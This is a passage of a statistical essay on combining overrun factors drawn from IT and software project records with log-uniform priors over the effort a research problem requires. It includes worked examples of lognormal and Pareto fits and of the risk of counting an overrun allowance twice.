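# Overrun factors and priors over required effort: what heavy-tailed underestimation does to beliefs about how hard a problem is

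## Required effort, estimated effort and the factor between them

People who plan research have to estimate how much work a problem will take before anyone has solved it. Estimates for a bridge or a payroll system can draw on earlier projects of the same kind. Some problems have no close precedent, such as proving an open conjecture in mathematics, building an economical fusion reactor, or AI alignment, which means making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Honest estimates for these problems often span several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Such an estimate can be written as a prior, a probability distribution that represents someone's beliefs before they see the evidence in question. One common prior gives each order of magnitude in the range equal probability.

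Records of ordinary projects are a different kind of evidence. Projects often take more than their planners estimated, and a few take many times more. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports that among 5,392 IT projects, extreme overruns were far more common than a bell curve would predict. It is not obvious how this finding should change a guess that was already very wide.

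A planner at a research foundation thinks a certain problem will need between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year. Nothing she knows favours one part of the range, so she gives every tenfold stretch the same probability, whether it runs from 10 to 100 or from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The field will have spent about 1,000 researcher-years by the date when a solution matters, and her distribution gives a 40% chance that this will be enough. Then she recalls that projects overrun. She could double every figure in her range, multiply by a factor that is usually near 1 or 2 but occasionally 50, or leave the range alone because she made it so wide to allow for hard problems dragging on.

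Choosing between these takes some notation. Required effort, written D, is the total amount of resources at which work solves the problem; anything less does not solve it. Estimated effort, G, is what people judge beforehand that the problem will take. The overrun factor, K, is actual effort divided by estimated effort, so that

D = K × G.

A team that estimated 200 researcher-years and used 300 had a K of 1.5. If it had used 150, K would have been 0.75, an underrun. Published figures usually give the excess as a percentage, so a project 45% over budget has a K of 1.45, and one 700% over has a K of 8. Flyvbjerg and colleagues review a study by Little that recorded the ratio directly, but for time instead of effort. Across 106 software projects at one company, the actual duration averaged about twice the estimate.

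### Why multiplying slides and smears the curve

Wide guesses are easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the relation above becomes

ln D = ln K + ln G,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If K were exactly 2 for every project, each point of the curve for G would move to the right by ln 2, about 0.69, and the curve would keep its shape. On an ordinary scale the same doubling looks like a violent stretch, since it moves an estimate of 10 by 10 and an estimate of 100,000 by 100,000.

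K is not a fixed number, though. Suppose the estimate is exactly 100 researcher-years and K is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 10. Then D is 100, 300 or 1,000, and a single spike on the log scale has become three spikes at nearly equal distances. A curve for G amounts to a great many such points, each of which spreads out in the same way. The curve for D is therefore the curve for G after it has slid by the average of ln K and smeared by however much ln K varies. In symbols, if f is the density of ln G and h the density of ln K, the density of ln D at a point u is

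∫ f(u − v) h(v) dv,

an operation called convolution. The formula holds when K is independent of G, meaning that large estimates and small ones are equally prone to overrun by a given factor. In that case the averages of ln K and ln G add, and so do their variances.

If the planner's range describes the estimated effort G, multiplying it by K gives a range for the required effort D, but if she was already thinking about D, the range doesn't need to be multiplied.

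### Three distributions, and the gap between median and mean

K and G each need a probability distribution, usually from one of three families. In each family, the median (the value with half the probability on either side) can be far below the mean (the probability-weighted average).

A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to every doubling between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. Its density at x is 1/(xw), where w = ln(b/a), and the probability that the quantity is at most x is ln(x/a)/w. The median is √(ab) and the mean is (b − a)/w. For example, the range from 1 to 16 contains four doublings, each with probability 25%, so the median is 4. The mean is 15/2.77, or about 5.4.

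A lognormal distribution is one whose logarithm follows the bell curve. Quantities that arise from many independent influences multiplied together tend towards it, much as sums tend towards the bell curve itself, and Little concluded that his ratios of actual to estimated duration followed it. With median m and spread σ (sigma, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm), the density is

exp(−(ln x − ln m)²/(2σ²)) / (xσ√(2π)),

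and the mean is m × exp(σ²/2). Take a median of 1,000 researcher-years and a sigma of 2. About 68% of the probability then lies within a factor of e², or 7.4, of the median on either side, which is to say between 135 and 7,390. The mean is also 7,390, and only 16% of outcomes exceed it.

A Pareto distribution has a minimum value x₀ and a tail exponent α (alpha), and the chance of exceeding any x above the minimum is

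(x₀/x)^α.

A Pareto distribution with minimum x₀ and tail exponent α has a median of x₀ × 2^(1/α). Its mean is x₀ × α/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. An overrun factor with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1.5 would have a median of 1.6 and a mean of 3, and would exceed 4 one time in eight and 100 one time in a thousand. Not every paper defines the exponent this way. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, which derives most of these formulas, uses the exponent of the density, which is larger by 1, so its condition for an infinite mean is an exponent of 2 or less. The same paper points out that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually only the upper part does, which is called a power-law tail.

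Lognormal and Pareto distributions can look similar in the middle but differ far out in the tail. In the Pareto example, each tenfold increase in the threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by about 32. In the lognormal example, the divisor keeps growing. The chance of exceeding 10,000 is 12.5%, falling to 1.1% for 100,000 and 0.03% for 1,000,000.

The figure a planner should quote depends on her situation. The median is the budget that gives even odds of finishing a single problem. The mean is the average effort per problem for a funder who supports many problems of the same kind until each is finished. Someone with one problem and a fixed budget needs the probability that D falls below that budget, which neither figure gives directly.

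### Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out that chance in a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He treats difficulty as a threshold, so that D resources solve the problem completely and any smaller amount does not solve it at all. If D were known, a graph of success against resources would be a single step. Because nobody knows D in advance, the probability of success rises smoothly as resources increase. He grants that resources are not all alike and that luck plays a part, but he expects neither to change the answer much.

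The model is for one-off problems that people need to solve only once and cannot easily place in a class of similar tasks. His contrast is proofreading, where experience with single pages makes the time for a 100,000-word book quite predictable. Breaking a research problem into sub-questions does not buy the same predictability, because one sub-question may hold essentially all the difficulty. (Most IT projects presumably sit nearer to proofreading than to fusion, which is a reason for some care in carrying their overrun factors across.)

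He starts from the extreme case of a person who understands nothing about the problem. Her beliefs should then have no preferred scale, meaning that their shape should be the same whether she counts effort in hours or in decades. Formally, p(cx) = g(c) p(x), where p is the density, c is the change of unit and g(c) is a factor that does not depend on x. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* proves that only power laws satisfy this condition. Setting x = 1 gives g(c) = p(c)/p(1). Substituting this, differentiating with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives x p′(x) = s p(x), where s is the constant p′(1)/p(1). The only solutions are p(x) = p(1) x^s.

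So ignorance of scale leads to a power law but does not determine its exponent. A stricter condition, that the probability of every interval stays the same when x is relabelled as cx, gives p(x) dx = c p(cx) dx, which forces p(x) to be proportional to 1/x. Nuclear TALENT's *Assigning probabilities (I)*, lecture notes for physicists, derives this result and adds that it is equivalent to a uniform density for log x within the allowed range. With bounds at a and b, it is the log-uniform prior.

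Neither version can be a probability distribution over all positive numbers, because the area under any pure power law is infinite. Cotton-Barratt avoids this by using the effort already spent. If z resources have gone in without success, D must be greater than z, and a power law steeper than 1/x, restricted to values above z, becomes a Pareto distribution with minimum z. The density 1/x still needs an upper bound. The tail exponent remains unknown. He saw no way to find it by reasoning alone and hoped that a broad collection of solved problems might provide it.

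He took the Pareto idea from Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who had applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a person. According to *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released the work, they were predicting when people will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, not when AGI will arrive. They concluded that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. This is because the Pareto density is highest at its minimum.

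That feature is one reason Cotton-Barratt was reluctant to stop at a Pareto distribution. The distribution implies a real chance of success in any minute, including the next, and people can often see that they are not that close. It also implies that the problem is certainly solvable.

Norton (2008) raises a more basic objection in *Ignorance and Indifference*. He argues that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution, because a wholly ignorant person would believe an outcome and each of its parts to the same degree. The planner is not ignorant in this sense, since she gives 40% to the range from 10 to 1,000 and only 20% to the part of it from 10 to 100. If Norton is right, no argument from ignorance can justify her prior, and she has to defend it as a judgement. This seems correct, but the log-uniform prior still has some support, because Cotton-Barratt's final argument for its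 shape does not need complete ignorance.

He asks instead for uncertainty about the order of magnitude, which means roughly that no range from X to 10X should hold more than 30% of the probability. He adds that the probability curve is likely to be smooth, with a single hump unless people have distinct ideas about how the solution might come. On a log scale such a curve is nowhere very steep, so a flat line approximates it over any moderate stretch. Extending that line across the plausible range gives the log-uniform distribution again, this time as an approximation. In his illustration, the approximation is never wrong by much more than a factor of 2 over the central range.

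Given the box, the chance of success by a budget z is the fraction of its width that lies to the left of z:

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

Every doubling of total effort inside the box therefore adds the same probability. As effort goes in without success, he removes the part of the box already covered and scales up the rest. He then uses the rescaled box to calculate the hazard, which is the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds.

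The 40% in such a case is a degree of belief that the budget will be enough to solve one particular problem. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field of problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. For such a field, a logarithmic curve describes both results and expectations, provided that benefits do not correlate much with difficulty and no single discovery dwarfs the others. He warns that the approximation can break down, particularly near the beginning and end of a field.

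### The planner's numbers before any correction

The planner has a = 10, b = 1,000,000 and a budget of z = 1,000. Her box has width ln(100,000) = 11.51, so her chance of success is ln(100)/ln(100,000) = 4.61/11.51, or 40%. Each factor of ten has a probability of 20%, which meets the 30% criterion, and each doubling has a probability of about 6%. A range of only three orders of magnitude would fail the criterion, because each factor of ten would have a probability of 33%.

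Her median is √(10 × 1,000,000), about 3,160 researcher-years. Her mean is 999,990/11.51, about 86,900, more than 27 times as large. In the integral for the mean, x cancels the x in the density 1/(xw), so every researcher-year of the range contributes equally. The stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 therefore supplies 90% of the mean with only 20% of the probability, and D has a 79% chance of being below its own mean. A planner who compared her budget of 1,000 with an expected effort of 86,900 would probably give up, even though the budget has a 40% chance of being enough.

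The bounds of such a prior matter, though they usually get the least thought. Firm knowledge about part of the problem also matters, and Cotton-Barratt gives two cases where he expects it to make the approximation fail. In one, the solution includes a predictable, repetitive component of known size as well as the uncertain part. In the other, a slow, repetitive method is known to work with a known amount of effort, and the only uncertainty is whether a quicker method exists. The table applies both cases to the planner's problem, with a routine component of 1,000 researcher-years and a fallback method that takes 100,000. It also shows the effect of moving each bound by a factor of ten.

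| Planner's beliefs | Chance of success by 1,000 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000,000 | 40% | 3,160 | 86,900 |
| Lower bound moved to 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 72,400 |
| Upper bound moved to 10,000,000 | 33% | 10,000 | 724,000 |
| Original range plus 1,000 of routine work | 0% | 4,160 | 87,900 |
| Original range, but a known method at 100,000 | 40% | 3,160 | 28,700 |

The routine component reduces the chance of success at the planner's budget to zero but barely changes the mean. At a budget of 100,000 it would make almost no difference to the chance of success, which stays at 80%. The fallback method moves the 20% of probability that lay above 100,000 to exactly that figure, which cuts the mean by two thirds and leaves the chance of success by 1,000 unchanged. Raising the upper bound multiplies the mean by more than eight but lowers the chance of success by only seven percentage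 points.

The curve also cannot be flat everywhere because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, a flat line that ran on forever in both directions would not be a probability distribution. Real beliefs fade out towards the ends, while a box stops abruptly. A box also leaves out the chance that the problem is impossible, which Cotton-Barratt expects some problems to be. The planner can easily add this chance. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that no amount of effort will be enough, and keeps her box for the remaining 90%, her chance of success by 1,000 researcher-years falls from 40% to 36%.

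## What finished projects show about the overrun factor

The planner has no record of how estimates like hers usually turn out. To multiply her range by an overrun factor, she needs a distribution for K, and the only evidence for one comes from projects that people estimated in advance and then finished. Nearly all the detailed records come from software and IT projects.

### The ratios in 4,677 IT projects

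Flyvbjerg and colleagues analysed the largest published set of finished projects in 2022. They asked 367 firms for project records, and 29 agreed. Some of the 29 were software suppliers and consultancies with many clients, so the records cover 2,739 projects at 872 firms. Freedom of information requests added 2,653 projects from 104 US government agencies. All of these projects finished between 2002 and 2014, and 4,677 of them had records of both estimated and actual cost. The estimate is the figure in the final business case, usually a "most likely" figure with at most 15% added for contingencies.

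K here is the ratio of actual cost to budget. The median was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8, an average overrun of 80%. The highest ratio was 280, for a small job customising workflow software. The job had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Of the 4,677 projects in the 2022 paper, 40% went over budget and 10.6% more than doubled it. The paper describes the 495 projects with a ratio above 2 as 26.5% of the observations, but that is their share of the projects that overran. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) supplied the count missing from the paper, which is 1,870 projects with a ratio above 1. A forecast that used 26.5% as the chance of a doubling would overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

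Ratios below 1 also need some care. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical cost overrun was zero, but 18% of projects went over by more than a quarter, typically by 130%. Over the previous four years, half of all projects had lost an average of 75% of their budgets. A ratio of 0.25 may therefore belong to a project that ran out of funding, which makes it weak evidence of what the original job would have required. If the 2022 records contain many projects like this, the lower half of the distribution understates the effort required to finish the original work.

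The data leave out terminated projects, because few organisations track their final costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that including them would make overruns look worse. They suspect the same of the firms that declined to share their records, since a firm that measures its overruns and is willing to show them probably manages its projects better than most. The size of both effects is unknown.

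### How heavy the tail is

Flyvbjerg and colleagues used a standard method to fit a power law to the large ratios. They first fitted all ratios above 1, choosing the exponent that makes the observed ratios most probable, which was 3.2. Because a power law may hold only above some higher ratio, they then tried different starting points and kept the one where the fitted curve lay closest to the data. That was a ratio of 2.0, with an exponent of 2.3.

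They checked how stable these figures were by bootstrapping, repeating the fit on 5,000 samples drawn with replacement from their data. The exponent averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The starting point varied much more, averaging 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.22. They also tested whether the data differed significantly from a power law. Two versions of the test gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.27, where a value below 0.05 would have counted against a power law.

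The 2.3 is the exponent of the density, so the tail exponent α is 1.3. That is high enough for a finite mean but not for a finite variance, which needs a tail exponent above 2. Among projects that more than double their estimates, the fitted curve has a mean ratio of 2 × 1.3/0.3, or 8.7. For the 495 projects, it predicts an average of 0.8 projects with a ratio above 280, so the job estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000 is about as extreme as the curve predicts for the worst case.

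For some projects the records also held effort and duration, and the same procedure gave the results below.

| Overrun in | Projects | Ratio where the fit starts | Density exponent | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Duration | 962 | 1.08 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Effort is the closest match to a quantity measured in researcher-years, and its tail is thinner than the tail for cost. But the sample is small, at 158 projects. The standard error of a fitted tail exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of projects in the tail. That would be 0.13 if all 158 projects lay in the tail, but most of them probably did not, so the error is probably larger. The effort figure doesn't contradict 1.3, but it is too imprecise to establish much else.

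Overruns appear even milder in older surveys of effort. In the literature that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed, four surveys of between 32 and 89 projects found average effort overruns of 16% to 36%. Samples this small often miss rare, extreme overruns. If costs follow the 2022 fit, about one project in 190 exceeds a ratio of 20, and a survey of 89 projects would have a 62% chance of including no such project.

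### Does the average exist?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues' best fit for IT project cost overruns has a tail exponent of 1.3, which implies that the average overrun exists, and they report a sample mean of 1.8. In their discussion, however, they write that the average "does not exist".

They base the claim on the fitted exponent, which fell as they started the fit further out. For starting points between 7.1 and 18.8, the density exponent was below 2. That means a tail exponent below 1, so the sample average keeps drifting upwards as more projects are added. They argue that the claim depends only on this stretch of the tail, not on the many ordinary projects with smaller overruns.

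Whether the mean is finite depends on how the tail behaves as the ratio grows without limit, so neither the ordinary projects nor the stretch between 7.1 and 18.8 can settle it. By their own account, the density exponent is below 2 only for starting points inside that window and is back above 2 beyond 18.8. The fitted curve puts about 95 projects above 7.1 and about 27 above 18.8, though the real counts are probably somewhat higher, since the largest overruns lie above the curve. With so few projects, the standard error of a tail exponent near 1 is about 0.1 at the lower end of the window and 0.2 at the upper end, so the data are compatible with an exponent slightly below 1 or slightly above it.

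The same question applies to the most recent study, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), in which Flyvbjerg, Budzier and three colleagues compared IT with 22 other types of project. They found that only IT had a tail exponent of 1 or less. Their figures are already tail exponents, unlike those in the 2022 paper. Percival, who summarises the study in his newsletter, gives the IT value as 0.92, with no margin of error. He reports 11,011 projects in all, 5,360 of them IT. About 41% of the IT projects went over budget, and 18% went over by more than half, with an average overrun of 453% in that group.

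The drop from 1.3 in 2022 to below 1, the most important threshold, more likely comes from where each fit starts than from a change in the data. The 2022 analysis had already found values below 1 further out in the tail. The data seem to have changed much less than the estimate. The share of projects over budget is almost the same as before (41% against 40%), and Percival's figures are again consistent with a mean ratio of about 1.8.

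The fit would also need about 530 projects in the tail for 0.92 to lie two standard errors below 1, and only 495 projects in the 2022 data exceeded a ratio of 2. The 2022 bootstrap doesn't rule out a tail exponent below 1 either, because two standard deviations below its average is 0.95. The tail exponent for IT costs seems to be near 1 and probably above it, but the mean could be infinite.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects, compared with the 80% from 2022. One project in six overran by 200% on average, so the other five-sixths came in about 8% under budget on average. A very heavy tail would be expected to make the mean rise as samples grow, but the increase is weak evidence for one because the two samples may differ in other ways.

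Other kinds of project overrun more often than IT projects, but by less extreme amounts. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn report in *Regression to the tail* that every Olympic Games since 1960 went over budget, by an average of 172%. Percival reports that 97% of the nuclear power projects in the 2025 study went over budget. *Solving for Project Risk Management*, a textbook, puts average cost growth at between 30% and 50%, depending on the application, and reports that for most kinds of work at least one project in seven more than doubles in cost. The frequency of overruns and the heaviness of the tail are separate properties of K, and IT combines a modest frequency with an extreme tail. This matters when choosing a distribution, because a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 makes every project overrun, which fits the Olympics but not IT.

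### Records that look lognormal

The main alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean however wide it is. In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) analysed 106 projects at Landmark Graphics, a Houston software company, and took their overrun ratios to be lognormal. The most extreme project ran close to 700% over. But he compared the lognormal curve only with the normal one. His data rule out a symmetrical bell curve, but they provide little evidence on whether a power law would have fitted as well.

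Records of individual tasks are far more plentiful than records of projects. These Are Systems' *Task estimation*, a newsletter article, describes a development team that missed a six-month estimate by a year and a half and then began comparing all its estimates with the time its developers actually worked. For tasks estimated at 2, 5 and 13 hours, the ratio of actual to estimated time followed the same lognormal distribution, with a median of 1 and a sigma of 1. Its mean is exp(½), or 1.65, and the developers' estimates were too low by about that factor on average, even when they tried to correct for it. The records belong to the company, so outsiders can't check the fit.

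In a comparable public dataset, developers at the company Software in Partnership (SiP) estimated each task in an in-house application that locked the estimate before work began, according to *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019). The lock prevented a common flaw in such records, where people revise their estimates as the work goes on and so erase the errors.

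Erik Bernhardsson, in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, fitted a curve to these data. He left out tasks estimated at 7 hours or less, because small tasks skewed the analysis and there was an odd spike at exactly 7. The remaining ratios had a median of exactly 1 and a mean of 1.81. The mean is presumably close to the 1.8 for IT costs by coincidence, since one dataset covers tasks that developers estimated in hours and the other covers projects with an average budget of $6.6 million.

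A single lognormal did not quite fit. Bernhardsson assumed that each task has its own sigma, drawn from an inverse gamma distribution, with some tasks much more uncertain than others. Averaging over the sigmas turns the bell curve for ln K into a Student t-distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. The fitted 99th percentile of K was 32, compared with about 10 for a single lognormal with a sigma of 1.

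Bernhardsson also concluded that the mean of K is infinite, but this follows from his choice of a Student t-distribution for ln K and would hold whatever the SiP data looked like. If y is ln K, the mean of K is the integral of e^y against the density of y. For large y, the density of a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom falls off in proportion to y^(−(ν + 1)). Since e^y grows faster than any power of y shrinks, the integral diverges for every value of ν.

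The 99.99th percentile of his curve is an overrun factor of 55 million, so one in 10,000 tasks estimated at 7 hours would take more than 40,000 years of continuous work. He suggests, half seriously, that these are the tasks that turn out to be impossible. His caveat that the model is subjective and that he has only one dataset is more useful. The 99th percentile is close enough to the data to be informative, but anything beyond it is extrapolation.

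Task records also cover units smaller than a project, and adding tasks together changes the distribution of the overrun ratio. Bernhardsson adds three tasks, each with an estimate of 1 week, a median of 1 week and a sigma of 1. The total has a median of 3.98 weeks, a mean of 4.95 and a 99th percentile of 18.85. Divided by the 3-week estimate, these are 1.33, 1.65 and 6.3, compared with 1, 1.65 and about 10 for a single task. So a team whose estimates match the median for every task will still usually overrun on the project, but its worst projects will overrun by a smaller factor than its worst tasks. This assumes that tasks overrun independently. If one problem delays them all, the 99th percentile falls less.

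One commenter on the These Are Systems article had measured whole projects and reported overrun factors with a 10th percentile of 1, a median of 2 and a 90th percentile of 4. A lognormal with those percentiles has a sigma of 0.54. The comment is anonymous and includes no data, but its figures fit the arithmetic, with a higher median and a narrower spread than the task records show.

### How well the data separate the two curves

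Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted both a power law and a lognormal to all ratios above 1 and compared the fits with Vuong's test, a test of whether the data are significantly more probable under one curve than the other. The power law fit clearly better (p < 0.001).

The lognormal that fit worse than the power law has a log-mean of 0.56 and a log standard deviation of 0.72, so its median is 1.75 and it puts 43% of its probability above 2. That figure rises to 55% if one discards the part of the curve below 1, where this selection contains no projects. According to the 2023 clarification, the true share is 26.5%. A power law starting at 1 with the reported density exponent of 3.2 comes much closer, at 22%. The reported lognormal is therefore a poor match even for ordinary overruns, and a lognormal cut off at 1 and refitted might have done considerably better. Vuong's test shows that the power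 law fits better than this particular lognormal, but the published figures don't establish that it fits better than lognormals in general.

As a second piece of evidence, they estimated the lognormal's starting point from the data and got a ratio of 10, and goodness-of-fit tests rejected the resulting curve with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. This evidence also has a weakness. In the bootstrap the lognormal tail held only 102 projects on average, against 791 for the power law, so the two curves were judged on very different portions of the data. The mean of the logarithm averaged −11.95 with a standard deviation of 17.18, so the data hardly constrained it.

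A little calculus shows why. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is minus its density exponent. The slope of a lognormal with log-mean μ and spread σ is

−(1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²),

which steepens as x grows, but slowly if σ is large. Taking the bootstrap averages at face value (μ = −11.95, σ = 3.42), the slope is −2.2 at a ratio of 10 and −2.4 at a ratio of 100. That is nearly a straight line, and nearly the same one as the power law with a density exponent of 2.3. Over the range where projects exist, a very wide lognormal and a power law can be almost the same curve. They part company further out, and there the lognormal has a finite mean by construction.

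The families are even harder to tell apart in smaller samples. A lognormal with a median of 2 and a sigma of 1 has a 5.4% chance of exceeding a ratio of 10, and a Pareto distribution from 1 with a tail exponent of 1.3 has a 5.0% chance. At a ratio of 100, the chances are about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 400. Seeing the difference requires projects that overran a hundredfold, and even if the Pareto distribution were exactly right, a sample of 106 projects like Little's would contain none about three times in four.

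The lognormal is still not the better description of IT costs, because the largest overruns lie above even the fitted power law, and a narrow lognormal would almost never produce them. The choice between the two distributions greatly changes the mean overrun, though it makes little difference for the great majority of projects.

### Whether the factor depends on the size of the estimate

The convolution formula requires K to be independent of G, which holds reasonably well in the cost data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues split their projects into three equal groups by estimated cost and found no significant difference between the tails (p = 0.863). They also found none between short, medium and long projects. The team described in the These Are Systems article saw the same curve for tasks of all sizes.

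Other task records show that the overrun factor depends slightly on the estimate. According to Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021), actual effort in the public datasets is roughly proportional to the estimate raised to the power 0.9, and this relation often explains about half of the variance. If so, the typical ratio of actual to estimated effort falls by about 21% for each tenfold increase in the estimate, though some of that fall could be an artefact, since random error in the estimates would also flatten the relation. Over the planner's whole range, from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, the rule would cut K by about two-thirds, but extending it that far would be reckless because most of these tasks took a few hours at most. Treating K as independent of the estimate is a workable assumption for the calculations that follow.

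### Four stand-ins for K

The evidence isn't enough to pick one distribution, so it makes sense to run the calculations with several and see which conclusions depend on the choice. The four below all treat K as independent of the estimate.

**A** is a lognormal with a median of 2 and a sigma of 1. The median comes from the whole-project records, where durations about double, and the sigma comes from the task records. Together they predict more large overruns than Little found. About nine of his 106 projects would have a ratio above 8, but his worst project had a ratio of about 8.

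**B** is a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 and has a tail exponent of 1.3, the 2022 value for IT costs.

**C** is a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 and has a tail exponent of 0.92, the 2025 value, which makes its mean infinite.

**D** is "IT-like" and copies the 2022 data most closely. It equals 1 with probability 0.894, and otherwise it is 2 times a draw from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1.3. The 10.6% of projects that more than doubled follow the fitted curve, and the rest all have a ratio of exactly 1. Setting the rest to 1 is crude, since many of them ran a little over or under, but the sample mean of 1.8 implies that their ratios average about 1. The mean of D is 0.894 + 0.106 × 8.67 = 1.81, which matches the sample.

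| Stand-in | Median | Mean | Chance K exceeds 2 | Exceeds 10 | Exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lognormal | 2.0 | 3.3 | 50% | 5.4% | 0.005% |
| B: Pareto, 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 41% | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| C: Pareto, 0.92 | 2.1 | infinite | 53% | 12% | 1.4% |
| D: IT-like | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10.6% | 1.3% | 0.07% |

B and C are more pessimistic than the data behind their exponents, because every project in them overruns, while 60% of those in the IT records did not. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted the exponent of 1.3 only to ratios above 2. B applies it to all ratios above 1, so 41% of projects exceed twice their estimates instead of 10.6%. C is even more pessimistic. Both are useful as stress tests, and if research overruns as reliably as the Olympics do, they may be closer to the truth than D.

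A problem estimated at 100 researcher-years exceeds the planner's budget of 1,000 if its overrun ratio is above 10. The chance of that (the column for ratios above 10) is 1.3% if overruns behave as they did in the IT records, about 5% under A or B, and 12% under C.

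## When the correction is legitimate and when it counts the same error twice

The planner now has a range from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years and four candidate distributions for K. The argument for multiplying them has three premises.

1. Required effort is estimated effort times a factor K, and finished projects reveal how K varies.
2. The planner's range describes estimates of the kind that people made for those projects.
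3. K varies in the same way whether the estimate is large or small.

If all of these premises hold, the range for D is the range for G multiplied by K, and her 40% is too high. The premise about her own range is the easiest to get wrong, because a range for G looks the same as a range for D when written down.

### Where the range came from

Suppose the planner asked researchers in the field how much work the problem would take. Their answers were spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and she had no reason to trust one more than another. Each answer is a judgement made before the work, so it can be too low, just as a project estimate can. Even if the best-informed researcher said 800, the problem may take 1,600. Her 40% is then only the chance that the best estimate is below 1,000, and she should multiply the estimates by the overrun factor.

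Now suppose she listed comparable solved problems, whose actual costs ran from 10 to 1,000,000. The founders of the most expensive one may have expected it to take 400,000. Its overrun of 2.5 is already in her upper bound, and multiplying by 2.5 again would give 2,500,000, more than any problem on her list has cost. This range describes D, so she should leave it alone. The range is still flawed because it omits problems that people abandoned or are still working on, many of which presumably need more effort. But K compares estimates with outcomes, so it can't measure the effect of those omissions.

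Cotton-Barratt's prior is about D, the difficulty itself, so the ends of his box are plausible values of D. Multiplying the box by K therefore counts the error twice if the planner who drew it followed this definition. She may not have. He also describes the prior as a gauge of how hard people would have thought the problem was before they started, and someone trying to state a range for D may find its ends by imagining how the work would go, which is how people produce estimates. The planner can check her upper bound by asking whether 1,000,000 is what a pessimist would forecast, or what she thinks the problem might require if even the pessimist's forecast fell short.

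Many ranges will already include some allowance for overruns. British transport planners have the same difficulty with road and rail estimates. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) measured overruns against the base cost, which is the estimate without any provision for risk or optimism, so its factors fit only estimates without such provisions. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) therefore tells planners to apply the uplift, a percentage increase based on past overruns, to the base cost. The department also advises them to add up the specific risks of their own project and investigate any large gap between the two results, but only one of the totals goes into the appraisal.

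HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* includes a worked example of a partial allowance. An infrastructure project has an estimated cost of £100 million and an uplift of 66%, or £66 million. Its planners identify a risk that would have added £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The estimate rises to £110 million and the uplift falls to £36 million, for a total of £146 million. Keeping the full uplift would have given £176 million, which would still include the £30 million that the planners had paid to remove.

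The same thing can happen to the planner's range. Say the researchers' forecasts stopped at 200,000, and she raised the upper bound to 1,000,000 because hard problems can take much longer than expected. Her chance of success by 1,000 was 47% with the original bound, and raising the bound cut it to 40%. If she had kept the original bound and multiplied by distribution A, the lognormal with a median of 2, the chance would also have been about 40%. The two adjustments give about the same chance at her budget, but different chances further up the range. If she makes both, the chance falls to 34%, partly because she counts the same allowance twice.

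### What people mean by an estimate

Even a forecast with no allowance in it can mean several things. Jørgensen, in *Communication of software cost estimates*, had 423 developers at 14 companies in Eastern Europe estimate the effort for four software systems and then choose the description closest to what they meant. For 37%, the estimate was the hours they would need if they met no major problems or almost none. Another 27% meant the most likely number of hours, 9% a number they were unlikely to exceed, and only 5% the median. The remaining 22% found the meaning hard to pin down or chose none of the descriptions. Developers at the same company disagreed almost as widely. Some developers may have settled on a meaning only when Jørgensen asked, but a planner who collects forecasts would have the same trouble interpreting them.

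These differences alone change K. For example, suppose a task's possible effort follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 hours and a sigma of 1, and the estimator knows that distribution exactly.

| Estimator reports | Figure given | Median K | Mean K | Chance of an overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 37 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 84% |
| Median | 100 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 50% |
| Mean | 165 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 31% |

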